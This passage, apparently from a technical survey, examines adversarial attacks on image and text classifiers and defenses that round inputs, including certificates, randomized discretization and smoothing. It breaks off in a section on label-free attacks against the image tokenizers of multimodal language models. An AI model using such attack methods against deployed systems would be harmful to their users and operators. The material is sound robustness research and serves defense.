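Even MNIST does not satisfy the theorem's assumptions, because its digits have grey pixels along their edges. Chen and colleagues therefore also devised a certificate, a computed proof that no attack within the budget changes the prediction on a given image. The certificate makes no assumptions about where the images come from.

The first step is to list the codewords that each pixel could round to after an attack. The attacker can move a pixel ε away from its nearest codeword and ε closer to another one. A codeword therefore goes on the list if its distance from the pixel is less than the distance to the nearest codeword plus 2ε. The second step is to run the network on every combination of listed codewords. If it gives the correct label each time, the image is certified.

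Take an image with three pixels, 0.05, 0.45 and 0.75, and the codewords 0 and 1:

| Pixel | Distance to nearest codeword | Distance to other codeword | Possible values at ε = 0.1 | Possible values at ε = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0 or 1 | 0 or 1 |
| 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 1 | 0 or 1 |

At ε = 0.1, the network can receive only 001 or 011. A classifier that outputs "yes" if any pixel is white (1) gives the same output for both, so the image is certified. At ε = 0.3, the network can receive four combinations, including 000. The classifier outputs "no" for 000, so certification fails.

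With greyscale images and two codewords, a failure of this kind is a real misclassification, because the attacker can push each listed pixel across the threshold independently. The list for colour codewords can include some the attacker cannot reach, so a failure does not prove that the attacker can cause a misclassification.

If n pixels can change from black to white or the reverse, there are 2ⁿ combinations to check. Chen and colleagues skipped images with more than 30 such pixels at ε = 0.05 and 0.1, and lowered this limit to 26 and then 25 at larger budgets. These are the results for the 10,000 MNIST test images:

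| Budget ε | Certified | Misclassified for some combination | Too many combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98.1% | 1.9% | 0% |
| 0.05 | 97.43% | 2.14% | 0.43% |
| 0.10 | 96.43% | 2.27% | 1.3% |
| 0.15 | 69.01% | 1.81% | 29.18% |
| 0.20 | 24.96% | 0.66% | 74.38% |
| 0.25 | 10.37% | 0.15% | 89.48% |
| 0.30 | 4.31% | 0.02% | 95.67% |

At ε = 0.1, the model is certified robust on 96.43% of the test images, compared with 94.18% for the best earlier method that Chen and colleagues cite, which was far more complicated. The model fails on at least 2.27% of the images, so its robust accuracy is between 96.43% and 97.73%. Allowing for the choice of test images lowers the certified figure to just under 95%, with 99% confidence. The certificate is much stronger evidence of robustness than any attack provides. It also shows that a defense can hide its gradients and still be robust if the data are simple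 enough.

At ε = 0.3, the certificate guarantees only 4.31% accuracy. The network appears to be the adversarially trained one, which kept 97.24% accuracy under a 100-step BPDA attack with the same kind of codebook, so its robust accuracy could be anywhere between the two figures. The low certified figure does not show that the network is weak, because the check found a misclassification on only two images and required too much computation for almost all the others.

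The high figure is also hard to trust. The exhaustive check at ε = 0.1 found 2.27% of images misclassified, and the attack at ε = 0.3 found only 2.76%, even though the attacker can switch more than 25 pixels in nearly every image at that larger budget. The attack may therefore have missed some harmful changes.

### Building the gaps for misspelled words

Checking every combination works much better for text, where the designer can create the separation that pixels lack. *Robust Encodings* (Jones, Jia and colleagues, 2020) defends language models against deliberate typos. The attacker may edit each word once, by inserting, deleting or replacing a letter or by swapping two neighbouring letters, but can't change the first or last letter. This allows 431,842,320 versions of "the movie was miserable", and an average of about 10⁹⁷ versions of a review in one of the paper's datasets.

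The defense replaces each word with a code for its cluster. To form the clusters, Jones and colleagues took the 100,000 most frequent words and linked any two that share a possible typo. For example, "at" and "aunt" can both become "aut". All directly or indirectly linked words go into one cluster, so a typo of a vocabulary word never changes its code unless the typo creates another token that the encoding treats differently. But these clusters can be needlessly large, so a second version splits some of them, balancing stability (how few codes the typos of a word can produce) against fidelity (how well the codes keep frequent words apart). A typo that could come from words in different clusters gets the code of the most frequent of those words.

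They then trained BERT, a widely used language model, on the codes and tested it on six language tasks. The table gives average accuracy:

| System | No typos | Typos found by a heuristic search | All allowed typos |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 86.2% | 6.6% | not computed |
| BERT with a typo corrector | 78.2% | 35.3% | not computed |
| BERT with fully linked clusters | 72.7% | 70.6% | 70.0% |
| BERT with balanced clusters | 76.1% | 73.4% | 71.3% |

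The last column is exact because most sentences have only a few possible codings, even though they can be misspelled in a huge number of ways. With balanced clusters, 66% of sentences in the movie-review dataset have only one possible coding. Jones and colleagues counted a sentence as a failure if it had more than 10,000 codings, which happened for 0.009% of test examples. Chen and colleagues had to give up on 95.67% of digits at ε = 0.3.

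Separation is possible here because most strings of letters are not words, which leaves gaps in the vocabulary. Merging words also does little harm if one of them is rare. The same construction would fail on brightness levels if all 256 occurred. At a budget of 8/255, an attacker can turn any two levels up to 16 apart into the same value. This would link level 0 to 16, 16 to 32, and so on up to 255, putting all levels in one cluster and giving every image the same encoding.

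Even for words, the separation reduces accuracy: BERT with balanced clusters is 10.1 points less accurate on correctly spelled text than ordinary BERT. The guarantee also does not cover two edits to the same word.

### Adding noise before rounding

Without gaps between pixel values, some pixels will always be close to a boundary. Zhang and Liang (2019), in *Defending against Whitebox Adversarial Attacks via Randomized Discretization*, added random noise before rounding, so that an attacker can change only the probability of each outcome. Their method has four steps:

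1. Draw s pixels at random from the image, add Gaussian noise to them, and choose k of them as cluster centres, favouring ones that are far apart.
2. Add independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value of the original image.
3. Replace each noisy pixel with the nearest centre.
4. Classify the result with an existing network, without retraining it. Repeat the process and take a majority vote.

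Suppose the centres are 0 and 1, and an attacker raises a grey pixel from 0.45 to 0.55. Ordinary rounding would turn it from black to white. With σ = 0.15, the attack only raises the probability that the pixel becomes white from 0.37 to 0.63.

To turn this into a proof, Zhang and Liang compared the random images that the method produces from a clean image x and an attacked image x′. They measured the difference with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero for identical distributions and grows as samples from them become easier to tell apart:

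KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(z)·ln(P(z)/Q(z))

For continuous values such as Gaussian noise, an integral replaces the sum. If the attacker changes a pixel value by ε, the two noisy versions have Gaussian distributions with centres ε apart, and their divergence is ε²/2σ². The noise is independent for each value, so the divergences add up. For an image with n values,

KL ≤ nε²/2σ².

The noisy image then goes through rounding and the network. By the data processing inequality, applying the same procedure to both distributions can't increase their divergence, since processing a sample never adds information about which distribution it came from. The bound for the noisy images therefore also holds for the predicted labels.

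Next, Pinsker's inequality converts the divergence into a difference in probabilities. The total variation distance, TV, is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event, and

TV ≤ √(KL/2).

Let m be the margin, the probability of the correct label minus that of the most likely wrong label. An attack can lower the first probability by at most TV and raise the second by at most TV. The margin after the attack is therefore at least

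m − 2·TV ≥ m − √(2·KL).

This is positive if KL < m²/2, and a majority vote over enough runs will then give the correct label with high probability.

The paper states this condition correctly in the text but reverses it in the formal proposition, which requires the KL bound minus m²/2, rather than m²/2 minus the KL bound, to be positive. Read literally, the proposition would certify an image only when the bound is too large to prove anything.

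### How much of the proof comes from rounding

The margin cannot exceed 1, so the total divergence must stay below 0.5, however many pixels the image has. This is a severe limit for noise alone. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, and Zhang and Liang used σ = 0.15. At ε = 0.05, the bound on the divergence is 784 × 0.05²/(2 × 0.15²), or about 44. If the correct label has probability 95% and the runner-up 5%, then m = 0.9 and the limit is 0.405. Noise alone would certify this image only up to ε ≈ 0.005.

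Rounding can reduce the divergence enormously if pixels lie close to the centres. With fixed centres at 0 and 1, a black pixel becomes white with probability 0.04% before an attack of 0.05 and 0.13% after it. These distributions are almost identical. A mid-grey pixel gains much less:

| Pixel | Divergence from noise alone at ε = 0.05 | Divergence after rounding |
|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | 0.056 | 0.0004 |
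| 0.5 | 0.056 | 0.035 |

For a digit made only of pure black and white pixels, the total divergence after rounding is 0.34, below the limit of 0.405. Rounding therefore raises the certified budget about tenfold, from 0.005 to 0.05. But a mid-grey pixel contributes as much divergence as 82 black ones, and three are enough to exceed the limit, so separability matters for random rounding too.

Choosing the centres from the image adds another term, because the attacker can influence the choice. With s = 100 and a noise level of 0.15 for the sampled pixels, as in the MNIST experiments, this term is 100ε²/(2 × 0.15²), which already reaches the limit of 0.5 at ε = 0.015. Using fixed centres removes the term, an option Zhang and Liang mention. They presumably used fixed centres or other settings for their MNIST certificates at larger budgets.

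Divergences add up over pixels, so shrinking the image also improves the certificate. For budgets between 0.07 and 0.1, Zhang and Liang reduced each digit to 7 × 7 pixels before adding noise, then enlarged it again for the network. With a suitable degree of shrinking at each budget, the certified accuracy was always higher than the undefended network's accuracy under attack, though at ε = 0.1 the latter was only 12.0%. Shrinking the digits improved the certificate partly at the classifier's detriment, since it also lowered the accuracy measured under attack.

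### Results under attack

Without shrinking, Zhang and Liang's randomized discretization kept 94.4% accuracy on MNIST under a 40-step PGD attack at ε = 0.1. Noise alone did better than no defense but substantially worse than noise with rounding. The 94.4% is impressive for a network without adversarial training, but it is only an upper bound on robust accuracy. Chen and colleagues certified 96.43% accuracy at the same budget with an ordinary threshold, apparently on an adversarially trained network. Zhang and Liang cite a training method by Gowal and colleagues that achieved 97.7% certified accuracy. Adding their defense to an adversarially trained MNIST network slightly reduced its robustness.

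The ImageNet experiments separate noise and rounding more clearly. Zhang and Liang used 1,000 photographs, a noise level of 32 and five colours per image, with budgets and noise measured on the scale from 0 to 255. The table shows accuracy under a 10-step PGD attack:

| Defense | ε = 1 | ε = 2 | ε = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.0% | 6.0% | 2.3% |
| Rounding to 4 levels per channel | 20.4% | 8.7% | 3.4% |
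| Noise alone | 57.3% | 29.9% | 11.4% |
| Noise, then rounding to 5 colours | 56.0% | 46.0% | 29.4% |
| Noise, then a weighted average of 5 colours | 60.7% | 48.3% | 28.3% |

At ε = 1, noise accounts for the whole gain of the rounded version. At ε = 4, rounding after the noise adds 18 points, while rounding without noise adds about one. However, one kind of rounding uses a fixed grid of 64 colours, and the other picks five colours to suit each photograph. The choice of colours matters, since the weighted-average version fell to 15.9% at ε = 4 with eight fixed colours. But Zhang and Liang's own method also had very low accuracy when they tried it without noise.

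They attacked the weighted-average version directly, since it is differentiable, and reused those adversarial examples on the rounded version. This is a weak test of the rounded version, because the attack's forward pass did not use the real rounding. The weighted-average version does not have this problem, and its similar scores give the results some support. The attack averaged 100 gradients at each step to cancel out the noise, but it took only ten steps, too few to show that accuracy had stopped falling.

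No later work appears to have attacked randomized discretization specifically, but related defenses have been broken. *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses*, by Gao, Shumailov and colleagues, re-examined five randomized defenses that earlier attacks had broken by averaging gradients. Ordinary PGD without averaging, usually with more or smaller steps, still succeeded on 96.1% to 100% of images, because its repeated steps averaged out the limited randomness. Zhang and Liang's noise is strong, so an attack on their defense may need more averaging. A longer attack would test whether the defense holds.

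Gao and colleagues also showed that such a defense becomes less effective as the network learns to ignore its randomness. This matters for randomized discretization, which uses a network that was never trained on noisy, five-colour images. In one experiment with less noise and ten colours, the defense lowered clean accuracy from 97.1% to 88.6%. Retraining the network on processed images would probably recover some of that accuracy, but could also remove some of the robustness measured under attack.

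### Better bounds and large images

On ImageNet, Zhang and Liang's certificates are useful only for ε below 0.1 on the scale from 0 to 255, a tenth of the smallest change that an 8-bit image file can store. Later work on randomized smoothing showed that this is partly because the proof is loose. Like Zhang and Liang's method, randomized smoothing classifies many noisy copies of an image and takes a majority vote, but it does so without rounding.

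Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, found the best possible guarantee for Gaussian noise when nothing is known about the network except its label probabilities. If the top label has probability p and the runner-up has probability q, the vote is safe against any change of ℓ2 length less than

R = (σ/2)·(Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(q)),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. Zhang and Liang's argument, applied to noise alone, gives a radius of σ(p − q):

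| Probabilities of the top two labels | Radius from KL and Pinsker | Best possible radius |
|---|---|---|
| 60% and 40% | 0.20σ | 0.25σ |
| 95% and 5% | 0.90σ | 1.64σ |
| 99.9% and 0.1% | 1.00σ | 3.09σ |

The loss is small for close votes and large for decisive ones, because p − q cannot exceed 1. Hayes (2020) compared several other measures of divergence in *Extensions and limitations of randomized smoothing for robustness guarantees*. Using total variation directly, without Pinsker's inequality, gives almost the best radius for close votes but also falls short of it for decisive ones.

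Cohen and colleagues trained networks on noisy images and certified 49% of ImageNet test images at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5, with pixel values from 0 to 1. Dividing this radius by 388, the square root of the number of values in a 224 × 224 colour image, gives a certified ℓ∞ radius of about a third of one 8-bit level. At an ℓ∞ radius of about two levels, they certified only 12% of images.

A different kind of noise would not solve this problem. Blum, Dick and colleagues (2020), in *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images*, proved that any noise that protects every base classifier must grow in proportion to ε√n for almost all pixels. For CIFAR-10 at the usual budget, ε√n is about 1.7, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1. The exact requirement also depends on a constant and on the margin, but for large enough images the noise obscures the picture.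 *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* (2020) reached a similar conclusion for noise drawn independently for each pixel value, and found that Gaussian noise is essentially as good as any in this respect.

These limits apply to methods that assume nothing about the classifier, whereas a defender who rounds pixels knows something useful about it. That knowledge is why rounding could raise the certified budget tenfold for an ideal black-and-white digit. On ImageNet, however, rounding in Zhang and Liang's method reduced the divergence bound only to about a third of its value for noise alone. The certified budget grows with the square root of this improvement, so rounding made it only about 1.7 times larger. Vijitbenjaronk (2019), in *Certified adversarial robustness via randomized discretization*, proposed a related method with a guarantee that depends less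 strongly on the number of pixels.

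## Pixel statistics and the case against rounding natural images

Rounding removes many small changes to an image but enlarges those that cross a rounding boundary. A short calculation shows that these two effects nearly cancel in photographs.

### The average shift survives rounding

Suppose that buckets have width w and that every value within a bucket is equally likely. An attacker raises a pixel value by ε, which is smaller than w. The value crosses into the next bucket only if it was within ε of the boundary, which has probability ε/w. The rounded value then jumps by w. Otherwise it stays the same. The average change is

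(ε/w)·w + (1 − ε/w)·0 = ε,

exactly what it would be without rounding.

With 16 levels and the usual CIFAR-10 budget, w = 0.0625 and ε = 0.031, so just under half of the values jump by 0.0625. Take a linear classifier with 3,072 weights, all of size 1. Without rounding, the worst-case perturbation moves its score by 3,072 × 0.031, or about 95. With rounding, the shift still averages about 95, and its standard deviation is

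w·√(3,072·(ε/w)·(1 − ε/w)) ≈ 1.7.

The attacker therefore almost always gets a shift between 90 and 100. Rounding leaves the linear effect nearly intact.

The result doesn't account for the ends of the scale, where a pixel has no further bucket to enter. The standard deviation is also correct only if pixels cross boundaries independently. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph are alike and tend to cross together, which makes the total number of crossings more variable but doesn't change its average.

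The most important assumption is that the classifier is linear. A linear classifier has the same gradient at every image, so an attacker can ignore the rounding and still choose the best direction. In a deep network, coarse rounding changes the image so much that the gradient may change too. This helps explain why DINOv2 with three-level rounding kept 80% accuracy against perturbations that Belousov and colleagues had computed without the rounding. An attacker who knows about the rounding can instead compute the gradient at the rounded image, as BPDA does.

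A similar argument applies to their dithering defense. A perturbation that brightens or darkens a whole area should survive both dithering and blurring, since neither changes local averages much. Belousov and colleagues did not design an attack to search for smooth perturbations, but such an attack would be a natural next test.

### Why thermometer codes need a further argument

In the calculation, crossing a boundary always changes the score in proportion to the bucket width. A thermometer code has a separate learned weight for each boundary, so the change could be smaller, larger or in the opposite direction.

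The calculation extends to this case if the score is a sum of contributions from individual pixels. Let vₖ be the change in a pixel's contribution when its value rises past boundary k. If vₖ is positive, the attacker raises pixels just below the boundary. If it is negative, the attacker lowers pixels just above it. When all brightness values are equally likely, the average gain per pixel is

ε(|v₁| + |v₂| + …).

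The sum in brackets is at least as large as the difference between the contributions of a white pixel and a black one. If that difference is 1, the attacker gains at least ε per pixel, as with raw pixels. A response that rises and falls several times between black and white increases the attacker's gain.

A network can reduce this gain by responding less to single pixels or, if the data has gaps, by putting its large steps at brightness levels that few pixels have. The formula also doesn't cover deep networks in general, because their later layers combine pixels in nonlinear ways. The BPDA results in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* are strong evidence that training did not make the inventors' networks robust.

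### Gaps in digits, none in photographs

MNIST violates the assumption that all pixel values are equally likely. Chen and colleagues plotted a histogram of its pixel values and found that most are black or nearly white, with very few in between.

If MNIST pixel values were evenly distributed, about 470 of an image's 784 pixels (60%) would lie within 0.3 of the rounding boundary at 0.5. Chen and colleagues found that an attacker could change the codeword of only 47 pixels in the median digit, presumably with the same budget of 0.3.

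The researchers looked for clusters of colours in CIFAR-10, whose training images contain about 4 million distinct colours. They plotted samples of these colours in a cube with red, green and blue axes, and counted how many pixels lay within 8 levels of each colour in every channel. They saw no clearly separate clusters.

The pixels were very unevenly distributed, however. The most crowded neighbourhood held 1,567,080 pixels, about 3% of the 51.2 million in the training set, although it covers at most 0.03% of the cube. Many other neighbourhoods held only hundreds or a few thousand. The crowded ones lay along the line of greys, where red, green and blue are equal.

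Dense regions of pixels help a codebook only if there is empty space around them. The density-based algorithm chose codewords along the grey line because most pixels were there. According to Chen and colleagues, these codewords represent strong colours poorly and don't form well-separated clusters. This helps explain why fitting the codebook reduced the number of colours needed in their experiments but did not consistently improve robustness.

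### How many discretized images can an attacker reach?

Plots of colour samples are only a visual check, so Chen and colleagues also counted the discretized images that an attack could produce. As in their certificate, they listed the codewords to which each pixel could round after an attack, then multiplied the lengths of these lists to get the count.

In the median MNIST image, 47 pixels have two possible codewords and the others have one, which gives 2⁴⁷ possible images, or about 140 trillion. (The paper's text gives the product as about 47, but that is the number of changeable pixels.) For CIFAR-10 with 300 codewords, the median number of possible images is about 300²⁷⁶, which has 684 digits. An attacker would have about as many options if each of the 1,024 pixels could take between four and five colours.

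Rounding removes many of the attacker's options. Without it, an attacker with a budget of 8/255 can set a colour value to any of 17 levels, unless it is near either end of the scale. For 3,072 values, the number of possible images is 3,780 digits long. But an attacker needs only one misclassified image, and rounding still leaves 300²⁷⁶ candidates.

The count measures how much freedom the attacker has, not how often the attacker succeeds. A network that classified all 300²⁷⁶ images correctly would be perfectly robust on that photograph, but even two reachable images are enough for an attack to succeed if the network misclassifies either. Predicting robustness from the count therefore requires an assumption about the network.

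### The equivalence-class argument

Chen and colleagues supply such an assumption. They group all images that rounding turns into the same discretized image, and call each group an equivalence class. The network necessarily gives every image in a class the same label. Their argument then has three steps:

1. An ordinarily trained network is fragile, so the region within the attacker's budget is full of tiny areas to which the network gives other labels.
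2. To keep clean accuracy high, the equivalence classes have to be small. Many of them therefore fit within the budget, and most of the region lies outside the original image's own class.
3. Some area with another label is then very likely to lie in a different equivalence class, which the attacker can reach.

A example with single-pixel images illustrates the conflict between accuracy and robustness. The range from 0 to 1 is split into m equal intervals, which belong alternately to two classes. With m = 100 and ten evenly spaced codewords, each codeword covers five intervals of each class, so no classifier can do better than chance. With 100 codewords, one per interval, a classifier can label every clean image correctly, but an attacker can change the pixel by 0.01 to move any image into a neighbouring interval, which belongs to the other class.

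The example differs from photographs because its true labels change every 0.01, so no classifier could be robust to a change of that size, with or without rounding. A photograph of a dog still shows a dog after each pixel changes by 0.03. The alternating intervals resemble a fragile network's decisions more than they resemble the data.

The third step also has a gap, because it finds an altered image that the undefended network would misclassify, but the defended network receives only the rounded version. If the misclassified regions are tiny, rounding may move the image out of them.

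There are 300²⁷⁶ reachable discretized images. Even if only one in 10⁶⁰⁰ of them had a wrong label, more than 10⁸⁰ would be misclassified. This makes it plausible that adversarial examples exist, but it doesn't show that an attacker can find one.

### Broad regions instead of tiny pockets

Earlier experiments contradict the idea that adversarial examples occupy tiny areas. Goodfellow and colleagues moved an MNIST image steadily along the fast gradient sign direction and recorded the network's output. Once the image had moved far enough, the wrong label stayed the same over a wide range of distances ε. They concluded that adversarial examples fill broad, continuous regions rather than fine pockets scattered through the space.

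Agreement between different models supports this. Goodfellow and colleagues generated adversarial examples on a deep network and tested them on a simple linear classifier (softmax regression). When both models were wrong, they chose the same wrong label 84.6% of the time. They would not agree this often if adversarial examples lay in tiny pockets specific to one network.

Broad adversarial regions undermine the first step as written, but they don't strengthen the case for rounding. If the direction of a perturbation matters more than its exact position, the attacker only needs the rounded image to move far enough in the harmful direction, not to land in a small region. The average-shift calculation shows that the rounded image moves far enough for a linear classifier, and BPDA searches for such directions in deep networks.

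Both arguments depend on the network, so neither proves that rounding can never work as a defense. Chen and colleagues appropriately limited their conclusion to networks that are not already robust.

Theorems that adversarial examples are inevitable may not apply to natural images. Shafahi and colleagues' theorem assumes that no class of images is too densely concentrated anywhere in the space of possible images. In *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of assumption on the same photographs at several resolutions and found that the volume a class occupies shrank exponentially as the number of pixels grew. Under those conditions, the theorem can fail to guarantee that adversarial examples exist.

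Attacks nevertheless became easier at higher resolution, for both ordinary networks and networks trained to be robust. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether the cause is the geometry of the data or the design of the networks. A robust classifier of photographs may therefore exist even though pixel colours have no gaps between them. But rounding treats each pixel separately, so it cannot use structure found only in whole images.

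### A separate codebook for each photograph

A single photograph may have well-separated colours even if the whole dataset does not. A stop sign, for example, is mostly red and white. Feng, Feng and Prakash (2020), in *Content-Adaptive Pixel Discretization to Improve Model Robustness*, therefore chose a new codebook for every image.

Rounding can provably help on black-and-white digits recoloured with any two grey levels at least w apart. The defense puts the rounding boundary halfway between the darkest and brightest pixels in the image, so every pixel starts at least w/2 from the boundary. An attacker who can change each pixel by at most ε can also move the boundary by at most ε. The two groups of pixels therefore stay on opposite sides of the boundary if 2ε < w/2, or ε < w/4.

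For grey levels of 127 and 207 on a 0–255 scale, w is 80, so the defense tolerates any change smaller than 20 levels. A fixed codebook of 0 and 255 has its boundary at 127.5, so an attacker can push the darker pixels across it with a one-level change.

For photographs, Feng and colleagues grouped each image's colours with a form of k-means and discarded colours that were too close together. Some versions first blurred the image, with less blur near edges. All the networks had adversarial training. These are their robust accuracies under ℓ∞ attacks:

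| Dataset | No codebook | Fixed codebook | Codebook for each image | Blur, then codebook for each image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 51.7% | 52.9% | 50.1% | 52.0% |
| RESISC45 (aerial photographs) | 43.9% | 46.3% | 45.2% | 53.3% |
| Imagenette (ten ImageNet classes) | 76.0% | 78.7% | 79.9% | 80.7% |

The perturbation budget was 0.031 for CIFAR-10 and the aerial photographs, and 4/255 for Imagenette. Codebooks for individual images did not help on CIFAR-10, and most of the gain on the aerial photographs came with the blur. On Imagenette, they added 3.9 points without blur, but a fixed codebook already added 2.7.

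Retraining may account for some of these gains, because Feng and colleagues retrained the networks with the new processing but not the ones with a fixed codebook. On the aerial photographs, clean accuracy also rose, from 82.0% to 88.2%.

The attack may also have missed weaknesses in the defense, because it used BPDA with the identity function, which ignores the attacker's influence on the choice of colours. A gradient-free attack with 1,000 iterations per image gave similar trends, but the gradient-free attack that broke thermometer encoding used up to 180,000 queries.

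The equivalence-class argument does not rule out modest gains of this kind, because it assumes a fragile network. Such gains still need careful testing, since a better attack later eliminated the one Amini and colleagues had reported for an adversarially trained network.

### Giving CIFAR-10 the pixels of MNIST

MNIST and CIFAR-10 differ in much more than their pixel values, so comparing them leaves the cause uncertain. To isolate the effect of pixel values, Ding, Lui and colleagues (2019), in *On the Sensitivity of Adversarial Robustness to Input Data Distributions*, changed their distribution within each dataset while keeping the pictures recognizable.

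They made CIFAR-10 more like MNIST by pushing every colour value towards 0 or 1. For a saturation level p, a value x becomes

½ + ½·sign(2x − 1)·|2x − 1|^(2/p).

Level 2 leaves the image unchanged, and an infinite level turns every value into 0 or 1. Level 16 changes 0.66 to 0.93 and 0.45 to 0.13.

This opens a gap around mid-grey. The 8-bit values closest to 0.5 are 127/255 and 128/255, which are almost equal. At level 8 they become about 0.375 and 0.625, with no values between them. The second column of the table gives the width of this gap, calculated from the formula. The other columns give the measured accuracies, with a budget of 8/255 for the attack:

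| Saturation level | Gap around mid-grey | Clean accuracy, ordinary training | Clean accuracy, adversarial training | Robust accuracy, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (original) | 0.004 | 95.0% | 85.4% | 43.2% |
| 3 | 0.025 | 94.5% | 82.9% | 51.7% |
| 4 | 0.063 | 93.8% | 80.4% | 64.0% |
| 8 | 0.25 | 93.3% | 80.4% | 78.1% |
| 16 | 0.50 | 92.9% | 79.9% | 79.4% |
| Infinite | 1 | 80.3% | 80.0% | 79.7% |

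Robust accuracy rose by 36 points between the original images and level 16, while clean accuracy under ordinary training fell by only two points. Most of the gain came as the gap grew past 0.063, twice the budget. No attack within the budget can move a value across a gap wider than that.

Separability also explains why robust accuracy levels off at about 80%. At level 8 or higher, a threshold at 0.5 would undo every attack within the budget and turn the image into its fully saturated version. An ordinary network classifies 80.3% of those saturated images correctly, so a thresholded network would provably reach the same robust accuracy. The plateau is therefore not due to weak attacks. Finer shading still helps with clean images, but an attacker can alter much of it.

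Ding and colleagues also did the reverse, making MNIST less binary by smoothing the digits, which added grey around the strokes. At a perturbation budget of 0.3, robust accuracy was 98.1% on purely black-and-white digits, 95.1% on the originals and 83.1% on the most heavily smoothed ones. Ordinary networks classified at least 98.5% of the clean images correctly in every version.

The difference was even larger for proven error bounds. A training method with a built-in certificate guaranteed an error under attack of at most 3.00% on black-and-white digits, compared with at most 37.70% on the original digits.

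A dataset can be harder to classify and yet easier to defend. Ding and colleagues replaced the pictures in Fashion-MNIST with black-and-white outlines. With ordinary training, accuracy was lower on the outlines (88.3%) than on the full pictures (92.7%). With adversarial training, the outlines raised clean accuracy from 81.2% to 87.2% and robust accuracy from 65.3% to 86.6%.

They then tested two simpler explanations. One was that saturation limits the attacker, because pixels at 0 or 1 can move in only one direction. This reduces the volume of images within the attacker's reach by a factor of about 2²⁹⁸⁸. But when the researchers let the attack leave the range from 0 to 1, robust accuracy on fully saturated images fell only from 79.7% to 79.4%. The lost volume made little difference, which is another reason to be cautious about drawing conclusions from counts of reachable images.

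Saturation also moves images of different classes farther apart. To test whether this distance explains the robustness, Ding and colleagues reduced the contrast of black-and-white digits until the distance between classes matched that of a smoothed version. Robustness was still 98.6%, compared with 91.3% for the smoothed digits. This result is consistent with separability, because the two grey levels in the low-contrast digits were still 0.82 apart, more than twice the perturbation budget of 0.3.

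Ding and colleagues did not find a complete explanation. For instance, black-and-white digits and fully saturated photographs both contain only zeros and ones, but the amount of training data affected robustness differently for the two.

These gains do not carry over to a defense, because the attacker in these experiments received images that were already saturated. Someone defending a classifier of ordinary photographs has to saturate them after the attack, which can enlarge the attacker's change. At saturation level 16, a pixel value of 127/255 becomes 0.25, but if an attacker first raises it by 8/255, it becomes 0.85.

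Chen and colleagues rounded CIFAR-10 to two levels per channel, which produces essentially the same eight-colour images that Ding and colleagues used, but they applied the perturbation before the rounding instead of after it. After adversarial retraining, their network had 78.4% clean accuracy, close to the 80.0% of Ding and colleagues. At the same budget of 8/255, its robust accuracy was 38.3%, compared with 79.7% for Ding and colleagues.

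## Attacks on models that turn images into discrete tokens

Some current AI models discretize images for reasons unrelated to defense. Language models process sequences of tokens from a fixed vocabulary, so designers who want one model to handle both text and images often turn the images into tokens too. An image tokenizer does this with a codebook, much like the pixel codebooks described earlier. But its codewords describe regions or whole images instead of single pixels, and a deep network processes the image before any rounding.

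### From pixels to tokens

A tokenizer works in three steps:

1. An encoder, which is a deep network, maps the image to a set of vectors h₁ to h_T. In many designs each vector belongs to one cell of a grid laid over the image, while some newer ones produce a plain sequence without fixed positions.
2. A quantizer replaces each vector with the nearest codeword in a learned codebook. The codeword's index number is the token.
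3. Another model receives the tokens or their codewords and classifies the image or answers questions about it. A decoder can also turn the codewords back into a picture.

Training fits the encoder and the codebook together, so that the decoder can rebuild the original image from the codewords.

TiTok, a recent tokenizer, compresses a colour image of 256 × 256 pixels into 128 tokens from a codebook of 8,192 codewords. Each token carries 13 bits, so about 1.57 million bits of image become 1,664. There are 8192¹²⁸ possible encodings, a number with 501 digits. If a defense used a codebook of 300 colours, an attacker could reach more discretized versions of a single CIFAR-10 photograph than TiTok has possible encodings.

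Replacing each vector with its nearest codeword can discard small perturbations. As with pixels, a vector keeps its codeword if the attack moves it by less than half the difference between its distances to the two nearest codewords. For example, if the codewords are (1, 0) and (0, 1), the vector (0.8, 0.3) is 0.36 from the first and 1.06 from the second, so any movement shorter than 0.35 leaves its codeword unchanged.

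With a pixel codebook, the attacker's budget directly limits how far a value can move before rounding. In these models, it limits only the change to the pixels, and the encoder determines how far the vectors move. Small pixel changes can add up in the encoder, as they do in a linear classifier. With a budget of 2/255, a weighted sum of all 196,608 pixel values could shift by about 1,542 times the average weight magnitude before it reached the quantizer.

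A restriction on the encoder can prevent this. *Variational Inference with Latent Space Quantization for Adversarial Resilience* (2019) proposes a Lipschitz-constrained encoder, whose output can move at most a fixed multiple of the distance the input moves. Ordinary training does not impose this limit. If the multiple is small enough, the vectors stay within their margins. The paper reports that adversarial examples built with BPDA received the same codes as the original images, and attributes this to the constraint.

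### An attack that needs no labels

Bhagwatkar, Rish and colleagues (2026), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Discrete Image Tokenizers*, attacked the vectors before quantization. Their attack looks for a perturbation δ within the budget that makes

|h₁(x + δ) − h₁(x)|² + … + |h_T(x + δ) − h_T(x)|²

as large as possible. The encoder is differentiable, so PGD can follow the gradient of this sum. (They used APGD, a version that adjusts its own step size.) The attacker needs the encoder's weights but not the image's label, the codebook or the model that reads the tokens.

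They compared this with end-to-end attacks, which use the correct answer and the gradient of the whole system. These attacks get past the quantizer with BPDA, using the identity function as the stand-in. The tests covered UniTok, a tokenizer whose features can be matched with text to classify images; FuseLIP, an image-and-text model built on TiTok; and a language model that answers questions about images using UniTok. These are the accuracies:

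| Model and test | Clean | Label-free, 2/255 | End-to-end, 2/255 | Label-free, 4/255 | End-to-end, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniTok, ImageNet | 67.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| UniTok, Caltech101 (101 kinds of object) | 85.7% | 6.2% | 0.0% | 2.8% | 0.0% |
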